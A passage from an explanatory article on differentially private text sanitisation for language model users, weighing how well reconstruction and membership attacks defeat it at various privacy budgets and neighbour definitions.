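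Both chatbots brought the sanitised reviews closer in meaning to the originals, but GPT-4o-mini also removed some of each author's style and made the authors harder to identify. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that customers rewrite sanitised text this way before releasing it. Under the post-processing rule, this doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the rewriting uses only the sanitised text. But the prompt in these experiments also included three original reviews as examples, which a customer would have to replace with public ones.

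### How much the attacker has to know

A correctly calculated bound holds against every attacker, so none of these attacks would work well at a small ε. They succeed at larger ε, or where the guarantee covers less than a reader would assume from the stated ε. The attacks don't refute differential privacy, but that is little help to a customer who needs a large ε to get useful answers.

Defenders can also object that the tests give attackers too much information. Tong and colleagues assume the attacker knows every replacement probability and has similar text to learn from. Meisenbacher and colleagues assume the attacker knows the method and the privacy budget.

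These assumptions are reasonable for a model provider. A provider that supplies the customer's software will usually know the method, and BeamClean didn't need the amount of noise as an input. Similar text is also easy to find, and an attacker doesn't need much of it. When Tong and colleagues reduced their sample from 1,000 sentences to 200, the attack's success rate fell only from about 50% to 47%. The assumptions are much less reasonable in the tests by Pang and colleagues, where the models had already been exposed to the private text.

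### Names and other rare words

A language model can predict "diabetes" from its context much more easily than a patient's surname. Under ordinary local differential privacy at ε = 8, a surname that an attacker initially has a one-in-50,000 chance of guessing is still substantially protected, while a predictable word has almost no protection. The noise might therefore hide who a note is about even if the provider can tell that it concerns diabetes.

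Metric noise is less reliable for this purpose. A rare name may have few close neighbours in the embedding table, so the nearest token after adding noise is often still the name. Pang and colleagues give an example of a man's self-introduction sanitised at ε = 8 with the method of Feyisetan and colleagues. Many of the ordinary words changed, but "Tony", "Taichung" and "Nova Scotia" stayed the same. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe a later method, Mahalanobis, which changes the shape of the noise to deal with such sparse regions.

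BeamClean's results also don't suggest that the noise hides personal details better than other text. It recovered 60% of personal details in full, which is about what one would expect for three-token names if each token had an 86% chance of being right, its rate on ordinary news text. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets.

### What counts as a neighbouring input

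The guarantee that a stated ε provides also depends on which inputs the system's designers define as neighbours. The table shows what a stated ε of 1 means for two six-token sentences that differ in every position. The third and fourth rows assume that the two tokens in each position are 2.75 apart.

| Neighbouring inputs | Total budget for the two sentences | Highest chance of telling them apart |
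|---|---|---|
| Any two texts | 1 | 73% |
| Any two tokens in one position | 6 | 99.8% |
| Two tokens at distance 1, with the budget growing with distance | 16.5 | Over 99.999% |
| Two texts whose embeddings are within 0.1 of each other | About 67 | Almost 100% |
| Two words on the same replacement list | No limit if any pair is on different lists | 100% |

*Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (Lee, Khazaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition like the one in the fourth row, but for images. Customers training a model together also send one another activations from a middle layer, which helps when their datasets are very different. Each customer can first add noise with PixelDP, which treats two images as neighbours only if they are within a chosen distance (0.1 in the tests).

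Their smallest budget, ε = 0.2, applies only to images within the chosen distance of each other, here 0.1. If two such images are equally likely, an observer can pick the one the customer used at most 55% of the time. The budget grows in proportion to the distance between the images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the system measures straight-line distance, and one small colour image of 3,072 numbers is a slightly brighter copy of another, with every number 0.1 higher. The two are about 5.5 apart, which is 55 times the chosen distance, so the budget for telling them apart is about 11, and an observer could be 99.998% sure which one the customer used. Images of different objects would usually be even further apart.

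The attack results fit this weaker guarantee. Lee and colleagues tried to rebuild images from the shared activations and compared them with the originals using SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Laplace noise at ε = 0.2 lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.86 for one attack and from 0.94 to 0.72 for another. The noise also lowered accuracy on the same images from 75.3% to 69.8%.

The paper's main text describes the noised activations as differentially private with respect to the sender's local data, but according to an appendix, the guarantee covers only images within the chosen distance and doesn't hide whether a particular record was used. To protect individual records, Lee and colleagues separately tested noise on the training gradients, with privacy budgets (ε) between 10 and 20. Membership inference then did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52, although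 budgets that large would allow a stronger attack to do much better.
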